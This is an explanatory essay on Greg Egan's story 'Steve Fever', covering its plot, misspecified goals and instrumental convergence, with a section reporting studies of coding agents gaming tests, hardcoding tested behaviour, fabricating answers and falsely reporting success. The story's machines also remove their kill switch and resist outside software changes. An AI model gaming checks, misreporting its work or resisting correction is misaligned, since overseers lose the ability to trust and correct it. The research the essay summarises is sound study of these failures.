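# Greg Egan's short story "Steve Fever"

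## What is "Steve Fever", and what happens in it?

"Steve Fever" is a 2007 science fiction short story by the Australian writer Greg Egan. A dying scientist, Steve Hasluck, orders swarms of nanomachines (molecule-scale devices that can work on single cells) to save his life or, if they can't, to bring him back from the dead. He dies, and the machines escape. Thirty years later they are still trying to revive him, and they take over people for weeks at a time when some step in the work needs human help. The story follows one of these people, a fourteen-year-old farm boy named Lincoln, from the first dreams the machines give him to the day they let him go.

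Egan was born in Perth in 1961 and writes hard science fiction, the branch of the genre most careful about its science. His novel *Permutation City* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, and his novella "Oceanic" won a Hugo. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg* ranks him with Ted Chiang as perhaps the most rigorous speculative writer in the field.

MIT Technology Review (2007) put the story online on 15 October and printed it in the November/December issue, alongside a story by Bruce Sterling. The magazine's readers were technologists more than science fiction fans. The mathematician John Baez wrote on a mathematics and physics blog that he came across the story in his MIT alumni magazine (Baez, 2007, *Steve Fever*). Fiction was new to the magazine, and its editor had explained the decision to publish it that March. He argued that science fiction writers do more than predict,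 because they also imagine things that enthralled technologists later try to build (Pontin, 2007, *On Science Fiction*). Egan's machines do something similar with what they read on the Web, with much worse results.

Gardner Dozois reprinted the story in *The Year's Best Science Fiction: Twenty-Fifth Annual Collection* (2008). Worlds Without End's *Steve Fever* also lists it in two Egan collections from 2009, *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* and *Oceanic*. The story is not in *TRSF*, the magazine's 2011 fiction anthology, although some descriptions place it there. Big Sky Library's *Anthology series* lists that book's contents, which are new stories by twelve other writers. Egan's story in the series is "Zero for Conduct", from the 2013 volume.

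### How the machines got loose

Egan doesn't explain the history until Lincoln is already on the road to Atlanta. It begins with a medical team, including Hasluck, that was refining tiny surgical machines so that they could make their own decisions inside a patient. The team found an efficient way to share computing power across a whole swarm, which let the swarm run expert systems. These are programs that apply a long list of if-then rules, drawn from specialists' knowledge, to a particular case. The machines understood nothing, as the narrator points out, but they ran through the rules very fast and, with good rules, could cut many diseases short. Hasluck is a medical scientist whose instruments could run large programs, and not strictly an AI researcher, though people sometimes remember him as one.

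Then Hasluck learned that he had a kind of cancer that was on nobody's list. He injected nanomachines and samples of his tumour into a roomful of caged rats. The machines constantly monitored the tumour cells and built polymer antennas under the rats' skin to transmit data between the animals and out to Hasluck. He and his colleagues couldn't make sense of the data.

Since people hadn't found the cure, he then gave the swarms the job of finding it themselves, and each time they failed he gave them more to work with. He started with clinical databases, from which they were to extract their own rules, then added expert systems with some basic chemistry and physics. The swarms made discoveries about cell membranes and protein folding, but none of these helped him. Finally he installed a general-purpose engine for acquiring knowledge and gave it access to the entire Web.

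Along with access to the Web, the swarms were given two goals to guide what they read and how they rewrote themselves: to do no harm to their hosts, and to find a way to save Hasluck's life or, failing that, to resurrect him. Writers on AI would call this a misspecified goal, an instruction that leads to results its author did not want when it is followed as worded. Resurrection was less far-fetched than it sounds, because Hasluck had arranged for his body to be preserved in liquid nitrogen. The narration allows that the machines might then have spent the next thirty years carrying memories out of his frozen brain. But his car hit a tree at high speed outside Austin, Texas, and the fire destroyed his brain before it could be frozen.

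The swarms read about the accident in the news. They worked out that they would probably be incinerated, which mattered to them only because they had decided that their task was not over. The medical journals had nothing on reviving burnt flesh, but the swarms found encouragement on the websites of groups who believed in an intelligence explosion, the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Egan describes this belief without using the term, and in the story these groups include raising the dead in every list of the wonders to come.

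The swarms first escaped from their cages, then the building, then the city. The original nanomachines could not reproduce, and a simple chemical trigger would have destroyed them instantly. Somewhere in the sewers or the fields, they took each other apart until they could make copies, and they changed the design so that the new generation had no suicide switch and resisted outside interference with its software. The story calls these escaped, self-copying machines Stevelets, and the software they run as a swarm the Steveware.

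At first the Stevelets used only rats. Within months they met obstacles they could overcome only with human help, so they began to borrow people, filling them with ideas and compulsions that made them willing recruits. In the panic that followed, mobs burned harmless sleepwalkers to death. The government dropped napalm on grain fields to deprive rats of food and shelter, and bombed half the farms in the American Southeast, which everyone in Lincoln's day agrees made things worse. This period, known as the Crash, killed millions around the world. Lincoln does not blame all the deaths on human panic; he thinks only the Stevelets could have prevented many of them. Egan does not explain how those people died.

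By the time of the story, the fighting has become a slow technical contest. People queue for shots of counterware, which keeps the Stevelets out for a time. Experts release doctored Stevelets to try to cripple the swarms or make them register their work as done, but the Steveware keeps getting harder to fool.

### Lincoln goes to Atlanta

A few weeks after his fourteenth birthday, with the soybean harvest close, Lincoln begins to dream every night about leaving his parents' farm and hitching to Atlanta. In these oddly practical dreams, he plans how to collect tools to break into the larder his mother keeps locked, and how to get past the sensors that ring the farm. By day he finds flaws in the plan, and the next night he works on them. A covered irrigation ditch runs under the fence, but its metal grille is too strong for bolt cutters, and the welding torch that could cut it has a biometric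 lock. When the harvest starts, Lincoln deliberately gets a large stone caught in the combine, volunteers to repair the damage, and does it so well that his father, a little embarrassed, adds Lincoln's touch to the torch's authorized list.

Lincoln waits for a moonless night. He takes the larder door off its hinges, packs a week's food, crawls into the toolshed through a forgotten hole, and sends the family's German shepherd back to the house. Egan describes all this at some length, and it reads like a boy's adventure, with Lincoln rather proud of his cleverness. He has cut through part of the grille when his grandmother orders him out of the tunnel.

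She asks whether anyone is beating him or treating him badly, and nobody is. When she asks why, then, he needs to go, he has no answer, and he realises with shame that the obsession was never his. His grandmother has already recognised the fever of the title. She tells him he has "Ten billion idiot robots playing a game called Steve at Home" in his head, presumably a joke on SETI@home, the project that used people's idle computers to search for signals from aliens.

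Knowing this does not cure him. At the kitchen table he can still picture the whole route to the highway, and part of his mind keeps fixing the plan. He begs his parents to lock him in the basement. His father refuses, saying they will treat him like a human being, even if that means staying beside him everywhere he goes. A cure might take months or years. His grandmother suggests letting him "scratch his damned itch". She argues that every path the Stevelets try has a dead end, and that the sooner they reach this one, the sooner they will leave him alone. His father, suspicious, asks whether she is infected too. But the harvest keeps both parents on the farm, and in the end she drives him.

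On the way she asks Lincoln whether his "friends" object to the road through Macon. He hates the question, but he pictures the route anyway and feels a surge of approval that isn't his. They pass a burned-out factory, and she tells him it once housed a conclave, a gathering of infected people and animals that the Steveware assembles to test one idea. About a hundred people and thousands of animals spent three years there working on a time machine, from plans that some crackpot had put online. She quickly adds that the swarms have since learned to rotate their workers and rarely keep anyone for more than a month or two. Part of Lincoln recoils, but another part thinks a month away from the farm wouldn't be so bad.

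In Atlanta, Lincoln gives directions that are only half his own, and they arrive at a motel near the baseball stadium. The Steveware seems to have bought the motel. It has plenty of money, some stolen from infected people and much earned by selling what its rat factories make, from high-grade drugs to perfect fake designer shoes. A smiling receptionist hands over two keys before Lincoln has spoken. Three Stevologists, the government's specialists in the swarm, sit at a table in the lobby and seem to operate there openly. One of them, Dana, takes a sample of Lincoln's blood, since his counterware may have caught fragments of the Stevelets even though it failed to stop them.

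On the first morning the compulsion fades, and Lincoln's grandmother offers to take him home. He cannot tell whether the swarm has lost interest for the moment or is giving him a chance to back out. He stays, partly because he dreads that it would only summon him back and partly out of curiosity. For days nothing happens, and he watches television and walks in the park. He notices that he has not become a worshipper of Steve, whom he despises as much as ever. The Steveware has a use for him, much as he has a use for his phone, and does not need his agreement.

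The call comes early on the fifth day and takes Lincoln to a large soundproofed room with three other infected teenagers, a few adults who have come to look after them, four bicycles and four ladders. A dark mass of rats huddles against the wall. Lincoln spreads his arms and asks them what they want. They don't answer, and the room vanishes.

The narration then cuts, without explanation, to a boy named Ty, who is racing his friends Errol, Dan, Carlos and Chris along a dusty road on a school day. They crawl under a barbed-wire fence and climb a water tower, which Dan tags with spray paint while Chris leans out from the top of the ladder and films everyone on his new phone. Carlos makes Chris promise to keep the film off the Web. Afterwards they sit at the foot of the tower and pass the phone around. Nothing else happens in the scene, which is the happiest in the story.

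Lincoln has been playing Ty. During the scene he can't remember the farm, the Crash or even his mother's face. Afterwards he forgets most of the scene, though his grandmother describes the "playacting" she saw. The scene comes from Steve Hasluck's small-town childhood, and the swarm is using it to rebuild him in software. There were four teenagers in the room but there are five boys in the water tower scene, so one of the boys had no actor physically playing him. The Steveware has hidden which one, even changing Steve's name as the actors hear it, apparently in case their anger at him affects their acting.

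After three days' rest, Lincoln performs for four days in a row. Then, two weeks after his arrival, he wakes up knowing that the swarm has finished with him, and the receptionist politely asks for the keys. He thinks that perhaps Ty's family moved away and the boys lost touch. Egan doesn't say whether the Stevelets have left Lincoln's body or just stopped using it.

Dana debriefs him in the lobby. After he tells her everything he remembers, he asks whether the machines will eventually succeed, and she stops the recording before she replies. Lincoln is hopeful because all of Ty's friends seemed human to him. Dana is less hopeful and tells him that the swarm has already run these scenes thousands of times and is still adjusting its Steve to match what survives of the real one.

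During this talk Lincoln is not certain which boy was Steve, but as he walks out to the truck he thinks of him as Chris. The text never confirms this. Lincoln may be relying only on Dana's recent remark that the copy must pull the right faces for the camera, since Chris was the boy with the phone. He imagines Chris living for a few days, writing an e-mail or saying one wrong word on film, then losing his memory so that the swarm can start him again. Lincoln reflects that the Steveware is "infinitely patient, and infinitely stupid", and will carry on like this until the sun burns out. Tired, he gets in beside his grandmother and they drive home.

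## How do Steve's instructions go wrong?

Hasluck gives his swarms two goals. The first is "to do no harm to their hosts". The second is to find a way of saving his life and, if that fails, "to bring him back from the dead". In the version published in MIT Technology Review, the narrator paraphrases both goals in ordinary English and calls them clear. Egan never shows the program Hasluck installed, so it could contain a longer definition of harm, but nothing the Stevelets do suggests that it does.

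Hasluck wrote the goals for swarms that lived in caged rats. He had already changed the swarms' software several times and had good reason to think he could change it again. Two short goals may have seemed enough under those conditions.

### What counts as harm, and to whom

When Steve gave his instructions, the only hosts were laboratory rats. For a laboratory rat, harm means roughly injury, illness or death, and nobody asks whether the rat agreed to take part or wanted to be somewhere else. When the Stevelets moved into people, people became hosts too, and the Stevelets seem to have kept applying the same narrow definition of harm.

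The narrator says that the swarms did their first human recruits no physical harm. The Steveware acts as if harm meant only physical injury, though it never defines the word that way. It changes what Lincoln wants, tampers with his memory and steals from other people it has infected, all without injuring anyone's body.

The no-harm goal also leaves out everyone who isn't a host. On the drive to Atlanta, Lincoln is angry that the Stevelets "robbed his parents of two skilled pairs of hands", his own and his grandmother's, during the harvest. He can't see how they could think that harmless. But his parents aren't infected, as far as anyone knows, so their loss would not count even under a much wider definition of harm. His grandmother also considers only the host when she tells the family that the Stevelets won't harm Lincoln and only want to borrow him.

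Besides the bad wording, the Stevelets' poor judgment also causes trouble. Lincoln believes that they aspire to do no harm, and he has heard that they get better at it each year, but he thinks they are still too stupid and stubborn to rely on. The burned sleepwalkers, for example, were hosts who died because the swarm had gathered them into conclaves where mobs could find them. A swarm that could predict how frightened people behave would have seen the danger under almost any definition of harm. The Stevelets now release people much sooner, so they may have learned something since then. Egan doesn't explain the change, which could come from a better grasp of harm or from some practical advantage in fresh workers.

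Egan blames some of the Crash's deaths on human panic and bombing, without saying how many, and the only killings he describes are committed by people. Lincoln thinks the Stevelets could have prevented many of the other deaths, but they had no reason to try, because Hasluck's order not to harm their hosts didn't require them to protect anyone.

### A fallback harder than the task

The revival goal has no deadline or budget, and only the no-harm goal limits how it can be pursued. Hasluck apparently didn't specify which goal takes priority when the two conflict. The revival goal also lacks a stopping condition, which is a test for whether a task is finished or should be abandoned.

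Most medical tasks end on their own, because the patient recovers or dies. The words "failing that" make this order continue after the patient's death, with the fallback of bringing him back to life. A fallback is normally easier than the task it replaces, but raising the dead is much harder than curing a cancer. Hasluck's death therefore began the part of the order that has no end, and it also removed the person best placed to change the order.

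At the kitchen table, Lincoln's mother suggests that keeping him at home would be a dead end for the Stevelets too. His grandmother answers that they won't take a few setbacks and delays as proof that Atlanta is hopeless. She is right about how the order works. It doesn't specify how many failures would show that a task is impossible, so each failure rules out only one method.

Most of what alarms people about the Stevelets follows from this goal and requires neither malice nor a wish to survive. Egan makes this explicit in the breakout, when the machines escape the incinerator only because they could do nothing for Hasluck as smoke. Staying intact is an instrumental goal, which they pursue only because it helps them reach another goal. However, the narrator also mentions "whatever instincts their creator had given them", so Hasluck may have built in some of the caution himself.

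The reader has to infer the reasons for the steps after that, but they aren't hard to find. A search with no deadline will outlast the machines that begin it, so the machines need a way to make more of themselves. The suicide switch could end the search instantly, so they get rid of it. They resist new software from outside because it might give them a new goal, which would leave Hasluck dead. They use money because it gets them a motel without a fight, and they use people because people can do jobs that rats can't.

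Hasluck asked for one living man, not for any of these things. If he had told the swarm to find a buried treasure that did not exist, it would have had much the same reasons to escape, multiply, protect its software and get rich.

The Steveware shows some restraint. As he nears Atlanta, Lincoln wonders whether it has taken over the baseball stadium, but decides that would have made the news and escalated the war. It uses a nearby motel instead, and lets people go home when it has finished with them. Egan leaves open whether this restraint comes from the no-harm goal or from caution about provoking more bombing.

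### Why nobody can repair the order

Napalm and counterware both attack the machines but leave Steve's instructions unchanged. Isolating Lincoln would also have left them unchanged. He reflects that his parents could have wrapped him in foil to disrupt the Stevelets' radio signals and kept him in a tent with bottled air to block their chemical signals, but he would still have wanted to go to Atlanta.

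The experts' doctored Stevelets are a cleverer approach. Some carry the false message that the job is done, and a swarm that accepted this message would have no reason to continue. The Steveware has responded with verification and encryption. Egan gives little technical detail, but roughly, it checks claims before accepting them and scrambles its own messages so that outsiders can't easily forge them. The logic is the same as with the suicide switch. Accepting a false report of success would leave Hasluck dead, so checking such reports is part of reviving him, and the Steveware has more reason to improve those checks as the experts' deceptions improve.

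Some people still want to clone Hasluck from surviving pathology samples and present the swarm with a living Steve. The clone would be an identical twin born decades late, with none of Hasluck's memories, and the swarm already has his genome. Most experts doubt that the swarm would be satisfied, or that any amount of false information could convince it that the clone was anything more.

The Stevelets won't accept a clone of Hasluck, which is odd in a story about machines that follow an order too faithfully. A lazy or literal reading of the order might allow a clone, since it would have the right genes and a pulse. The Stevelets instead take "him" to mean the man himself, as Hasluck surely did. The damage comes from what the order leaves out, including how much harm or effort is acceptable, whether people must consent, and when to give up.

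### The same argument in technical papers

Egan's plot resembles an argument that writers on AI were making in the same years. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom reasoned that a system whose top goal is X would refuse to become one that pursues Y if that made X less likely, because X is its only standard for judging the change. The same reasoning explains why the Stevelets, whose goal is to revive Hasluck, fend off new software.

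Bostrom also warned, in a passage people quote less often, that the makers of such a machine might give it the limited goal of serving a small group, such as themselves, when it ought to serve people in general. Hasluck's order serves one man. Bostrom lists reanimating cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, among the technologies a superintelligence would likely develop. The Stevelets pick up a wilder version of that promise on the Web. Nothing in the story refers to Bostrom's paper, and Egan attributes the promise to various groups without naming any.

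Bostrom suggested that people would not always need to define a goal in detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really meant. This would not have helped Hasluck, because it requires a machine with some understanding of people, which his machines lacked.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro comes closer to Egan's sequence of events in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. He also argued that almost all of them will protect their goals from change and their measures of success from corruption. The Steveware's verification schemes protect its measure of success when they block a false report that the job is done. Omohundro also expected such systems to use their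 resources efficiently, but the Steveware wasted years on a time machine.

Omohundro posted the paper's abstract on 30 November 2007, about six weeks after Egan's story went online, and the paper came out in a conference volume in February 2008. So Egan can't have taken the breakout from the published paper, and nothing in the abstract suggests that Omohundro drew on Egan's story.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, as long as they are intelligent enough. That condition is awkward for Egan because his machines can plan an escape, redesign themselves and hold off government experts for decades, yet they can't tell that a set of time machine plans is nonsense. Some readers will find that combination hard to believe.

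A thought experiment published the month after the story suggests that Hasluck would have struggled to prevent these problems with better wording. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he tells the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people draw on everything they value to rule out such outcomes without noticing, and that no list of forbidden outcomes is long enough to replace that judgement.

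Hasluck gave the swarm only one prohibition, against doing harm. He could have added a ban on entering human bodies, but the swarm might then have bribed or blackmailed people instead. A deadline would probably have helped more than any further ban, because it would have ended the search whatever method the swarm had found.

### Does anyone still give machines written goals?

Stories like this one may teach the wrong lesson about today's AI. A commenter makes this complaint under *AI Fables* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer using the name Bard, who asked for short stories that explain ideas about AI. The post recommends tales of djinni and golems to show that a machine can do precisely what people tell it and still not do what they want. The commenter, who admits to having written such tales, advises writers to avoid them. They date from before deep learning, the method behind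 current AI, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Developers don't write a goal into the model as a line of code. The commenter argues that nobody can give a superintelligence a particular order, or preferences that would still hold as it grew smarter, so nobody could build one that faithfully carries out a badly worded wish.

Yudkowsky agrees, writing in a LessWrong comment (listed under *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*) that "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything". If he is right, the least realistic part of "Steve Fever" is that Hasluck installs two goals and the swarm keeps them through thirty years of rewriting itself.

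Others on the forum disagree. A reply under *AI Fables* defends these stories because they show why the wording of a wish matters, and adds that people may yet learn to give advanced systems specific orders. Matthew Barnett, answering Yudkowsky, argues that specifying exactly what we want seems easier now that language models exist. His argument favors written orders, but it counts against Egan's story in a different way, since a machine that understood ordinary English would presumably know that Hasluck did not want the Crash.

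Experiments suggest that a clear request is not enough. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a task that left very little room for misunderstanding. The agents had to rebuild a working data table for web pages in another programming framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. The instructions explicitly ruled out a one-off demo. The researchers scored the results with 222 automatic tests of the table's behaviour. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests as they worked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Six of those twelve runs came with a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

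Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. But the tests could only run on a demonstration page, and in seven of the twelve runs the agents had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into that page. The matching parts of the library were missing or did nothing. Ma and colleagues checked this by disabling library code. In one of the seven runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed, while the same change made 12 of them fail in a run with a working library. One agent reported success after writing a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

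That is only one task, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested somewhat older models in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The information available to the model showed that a script would check only whether every task had an answer in roughly the right format, and some models made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a model that was short of its sales quota could reach it by logging invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The models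 gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often after this training.

The researchers also tried adding the clause that Hasluck left out, telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve. In the empty-file setting, the rate of made-up answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The clause worked less well in two coding settings, where only a wrong answer could pass one of the tests.

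Other testers report the same behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

Machines still complete written tasks in ways that nobody wanted, but the coding agents only partly resemble the Stevelets. The agents passed the check without doing what was asked, whereas the Stevelets stick to the request and reject anything that only looks like success, including false messages and, most experts think, a clone. A swarm that behaved like the coding agents might have accepted the clone and stopped.

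## Why can the machines neither succeed nor stop?

The Stevelets have become good at rejecting false reports that Hasluck is alive, but they have no reliable way to recognise a true one. They also have no way to conclude that he is gone for good. Egan describes two ways they look for him, and either could go on forever.

### Ten thousand ideas from the Web

In the MIT Technology Review text, the swarms took "ten thousand crazy ideas about the world" from the Web and could not tell that the ideas were crazy, though they retained some rigour from their origins as medical software. A system that believed whatever it read might have stopped after building Steves out of sticks and leaves, as the narrator jokes, but the Stevelets took nothing on faith and began testing the ideas one at a time.

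Testing works well in science if you have some sense of which ideas are worth testing. A physicist would reject the time machine plans after a page or two because they conflict with so much that physicists already know. The Steveware can't do this, and its only way to dismiss a plan seems to be to try it, so a hundred people spent three years working on one in a factory near the highway. A time machine that doesn't run still proves little, since the plan may be nonsense or the builders may have made a mistake. Egan doesn't say why the project ended, but the factory is now a burned-out frame, so someone other than the Steveware may have ended it.

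A single conclave would need 30,000 years to test ten thousand ideas at three years each. But the swarm can run many conclaves at once, and most ideas must be quicker to test than a time machine, so it could conceivably test them all. Even then, the list may not include a method that works.

### Rebuilding Steve from his records

By Lincoln's time, the swarm is trying to simulate Steve. It has studied the anatomy of ten million human brains, and Dana thinks it could faithfully copy a particular brain into software if somebody gave it one. But Steve's brain burned in the crash, so the swarm must work backwards from what he left behind: his genome, films, blogs, and e-mails that he and people who knew him wrote. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers calls rebuilding a mind from records "reconstructive uploading" and distinguishes it from scanning a brain.

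Egan never describes the whole procedure, but the reader can infer most of it. The swarm builds a candidate Steve in software and chooses an episode from his life. It stages the episode with infected people as his friends, who follow a script so completely that they forget who they are. The candidate has no script and must write the e-mails and pull the faces himself. The swarm compares the results with the surviving records, and when they don't match, it adjusts him and runs the scene again. Lincoln imagines that it also wipes the boy's memory and changes the actors each time.

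Lincoln laughs at the idea that such a powerful system needs bicycles and teenagers. Dana explains that the swarm knows it doesn't fully understand consciousness, so it uses real people for the minor parts and concentrates on the star.

The water tower scene suggests how little a record may contain. If Lincoln is right that Chris was Steve, then Steve was holding the phone, and one of the boys points out that whoever holds it won't be in the film. Egan doesn't say whether a film of the real climb survives. If one does, the swarm could use it to check where Steve aimed the camera and perhaps what he said behind it, but not how his face looked or what he was thinking at the top of the ladder.

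### Why more records make the search harder

When Dana lists all the data the swarm has, Lincoln takes it as good news. She replies that a lot of data "sets the bar very high". More records give the swarm more to build from, but each is one more thing the candidate has to get right.

The average number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of records a candidate must match. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a candidate matches each record with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance of matching all *n* records is then 0.99^*n*, and the average number of attempts needed is 1/0.99^*n*. That is about 3 attempts for 100 records and about 23,000 for 1,000, which is Dana's rough figure for the fragments of Steve's life. For 10,000 records, it is a number with 44 digits.

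Real records are not independent. A boy who gets one e-mail to a friend right will probably get the next one right too, which makes the search easier than the illustration suggests. The swarm also adjusts its candidate after each failure. If it could raise his chance of getting each record right from 0.99 to 0.999, then 1,000 records would again take only about 3 attempts. The swarm's success therefore depends mostly on whether the adjustments bring him closer to Steve. After thousands of performances they haven't brought him close enough, and Egan doesn't indicate whether the candidate is improving.

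The real Steve might not pass either. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to 1,052 American adults twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. If Steve matched his own records at that rate, and the records were independent, he would need about nine billion attempts to reproduce 100 of them. An e-mail also leaves far more room for variation than a survey question. Egan doesn't say how strict the swarm's comparison is, and Lincoln only imagines the "one wrong word" that dooms the boy. But if Lincoln is right, the swarm could be rejecting candidates who match Steve's records as well as Steve himself would have.

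### What happens when language models imitate real people

Park and colleagues attempted a modest version of the swarm's project with living people, so the results could be checked. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The first version of the work, from 2024, reported that the simulations matched people's answers on the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. The revised version uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts such as age and gender, the model chose the person's actual answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than always picking the most common answer. Adding the interview raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. The extra material didn't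 help the model predict what people would do in economic games played for real money. With 80% of the interview transcript removed, survey accuracy was still 67.1%.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The researchers built models of individuals from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies in which each person and the matching model answered the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.748, but the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. A high accuracy score can therefore come mostly from predicting what people in general would say. The correlation between people and their models averaged only about 0.20, so the models were poor at predicting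 who would answer higher or lower than whom. These scores measure how well a model predicts answers to particular questions, not whether it has the person's memories or experiences anything.

### A perfect match would not settle it

If one of the swarm's candidates finally matched every record, this would show that he behaves as Steve did on the recorded occasions, but not necessarily on others. Dana compares the surviving fragments to the borders of a giant jigsaw puzzle, and many different pictures could fit inside the same border. Also, when a model is adjusted until it fits a set of data, that fit is weak evidence that it will be right about anything else. The swarm could hold some records back and test the candidate on those, but Egan doesn't say whether it does.

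A candidate who got everything right, including things nobody recorded, might still not be Steve. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. He is unsure whether uploading a brain while destroying the original would count as survival, though he leans towards thinking it would. People who share his optimism usually think survival depends on continuity of memory and other mental states. A Steve rebuilt from e-mails would have much less of that continuity than a scanned brain, because most of what Steve remembered was never in an e-mail.

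Dana also asks how the machines could know whether the candidate is conscious, when they aren't conscious themselves and Steve "never gave them a reverse Turing test". In an ordinary Turing test, a person exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. Dana's reverse test would be a checklist that the machines could apply to their own creation. Without one, she says, they have only the judgment of people like Lincoln.

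Lincoln is conscious, but it doesn't follow that he can detect consciousness in others. Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter". Lincoln's evidence is that none of Ty's four friends struck him as less than human. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a reason to distrust such impressions in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), where he compares some AI systems to the viceroy butterfly, which mimics the wing pattern of the toxic monarch. Once you know that the viceroy is a mimic, you can't judge from its wings whether it is toxic. Likewise, if designers have built or selected a system to show the outward signs of consciousness, those signs stop being good evidence of it. The swarm selects its Steve for writing the right e-mails and pulling the right faces, so he fits this description very well. Schwitzgebel adds that a mimic may have the hidden property anyway, so his argument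 weakens Lincoln's evidence without showing that the boy isn't conscious.

The boy's claim to be conscious depends largely on how the swarm builds its candidate, which Egan leaves vague. The claim is stronger if the swarm grows a detailed simulated brain, using Steve's genome and what it knows of ten million other brains. Chalmers supports this kind of claim by imagining tiny robots that enter a person's brain, learn to simulate its neurons and replace them one at a time. He finds it implausible that consciousness would vanish with a single neuron, or fade while the person noticed nothing, so he concludes that a complete functional copy would be conscious. His argument wouldn't cover a program the swarm had merely tuned to produce suitable e-mails and faces.

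Researchers have since worked on something like Dana's checklist. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes looking for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. These features can raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, but they can't settle the question while the theories are disputed. A swarm with this list would have better evidence than Lincoln's impressions, but not proof.

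Lincoln is an even worse judge of whether the boy is Steve, since he was born about sixteen years after Steve died. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ten years of one volunteer's private messages and asked people to rank real and imitation replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred some of the imitations to the real replies, while seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often picked the real ones.

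Friends make mistakes too. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers each chatted with him and with a system drawing on his old messages. They correctly identified him in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily be chance. These are small studies of one person each, but they suggest that Steve's old friends would judge a copy of him better than Lincoln could, though perhaps still not very well.

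### What computing power cannot buy

Dana mentions an estimate that the Stevelets have a hundred thousand times the computational resources of all the human brains that have ever existed. She doesn't say who made the estimate or how. Even if it is right, those resources help the Stevelets less than one might expect.

In the illustration with probability 0.99, a hundred thousand times as many attempts would let the swarm cope with only about 1,150 more records. The swarm can't make full use of its speed either, because its actors are real teenagers climbing ladders. At one performance a day, a single motel would need more than 60 years for 23,000 attempts. Presumably there are other motels, which would make the search faster. But no amount of computing can determine what would count as having Steve back, because Hasluck never specified it.

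Computing power can't help the swarm decide when to give up either, because its order has no stopping condition. After a failed performance, it can always change another variable. Human researchers in its position would eventually start to doubt the whole approach, as Dana seems to, or run out of money, but the swarm has plenty of money.

While Lincoln is acting, he doesn't want to spoil the charade. He hopes the Steveware will mistakenly believe that everything is going perfectly, so that it can put its finished Steve into a body and dissolve.

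### The boy who starts again

If the candidates are conscious, the swarm has been creating and erasing people, perhaps a million times over, as Lincoln imagines.

Egan had condemned something similar a few months before the story appeared, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers about *Permutation City* that he created in March 2007. He writes there that he most regrets the novel's uncritical treatment of characters who let intelligent life evolve inside a computer. Anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", he says, because billions of creatures would have to suffer and die along the way. He adds that breeding, assessing and killing millions of sentient programs to create AI "would be an abomination". The swarm treats its Steves in much the same way, though Egan was not writing about "Steve Fever", and the swarm is trying to recover an old mind instead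 of creating a new one.

Neither of Hasluck's goals protects the boy. The rule against harm covers hosts, and he is not a host, since he exists only as software that the Stevelets run. The order to save Steve doesn't cover him either, because the swarm does not count a candidate who fails the comparison as Steve. When the swarm erases him, it erases either somebody else or, if its judgment is wrong, the man it was supposed to save.

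Each time the swarm starts again, the boy loses everything he has lived through, and because the swarm adjusts him first, the next boy may not be quite the same person. One could argue that the harm is small, since the morning at the water tower is happy and a boy who doesn't know what comes next may have nothing to complain of. Lincoln also forgets most of the scenes he plays, and nobody thinks he has died, but he goes home afterwards with the rest of his memory intact.

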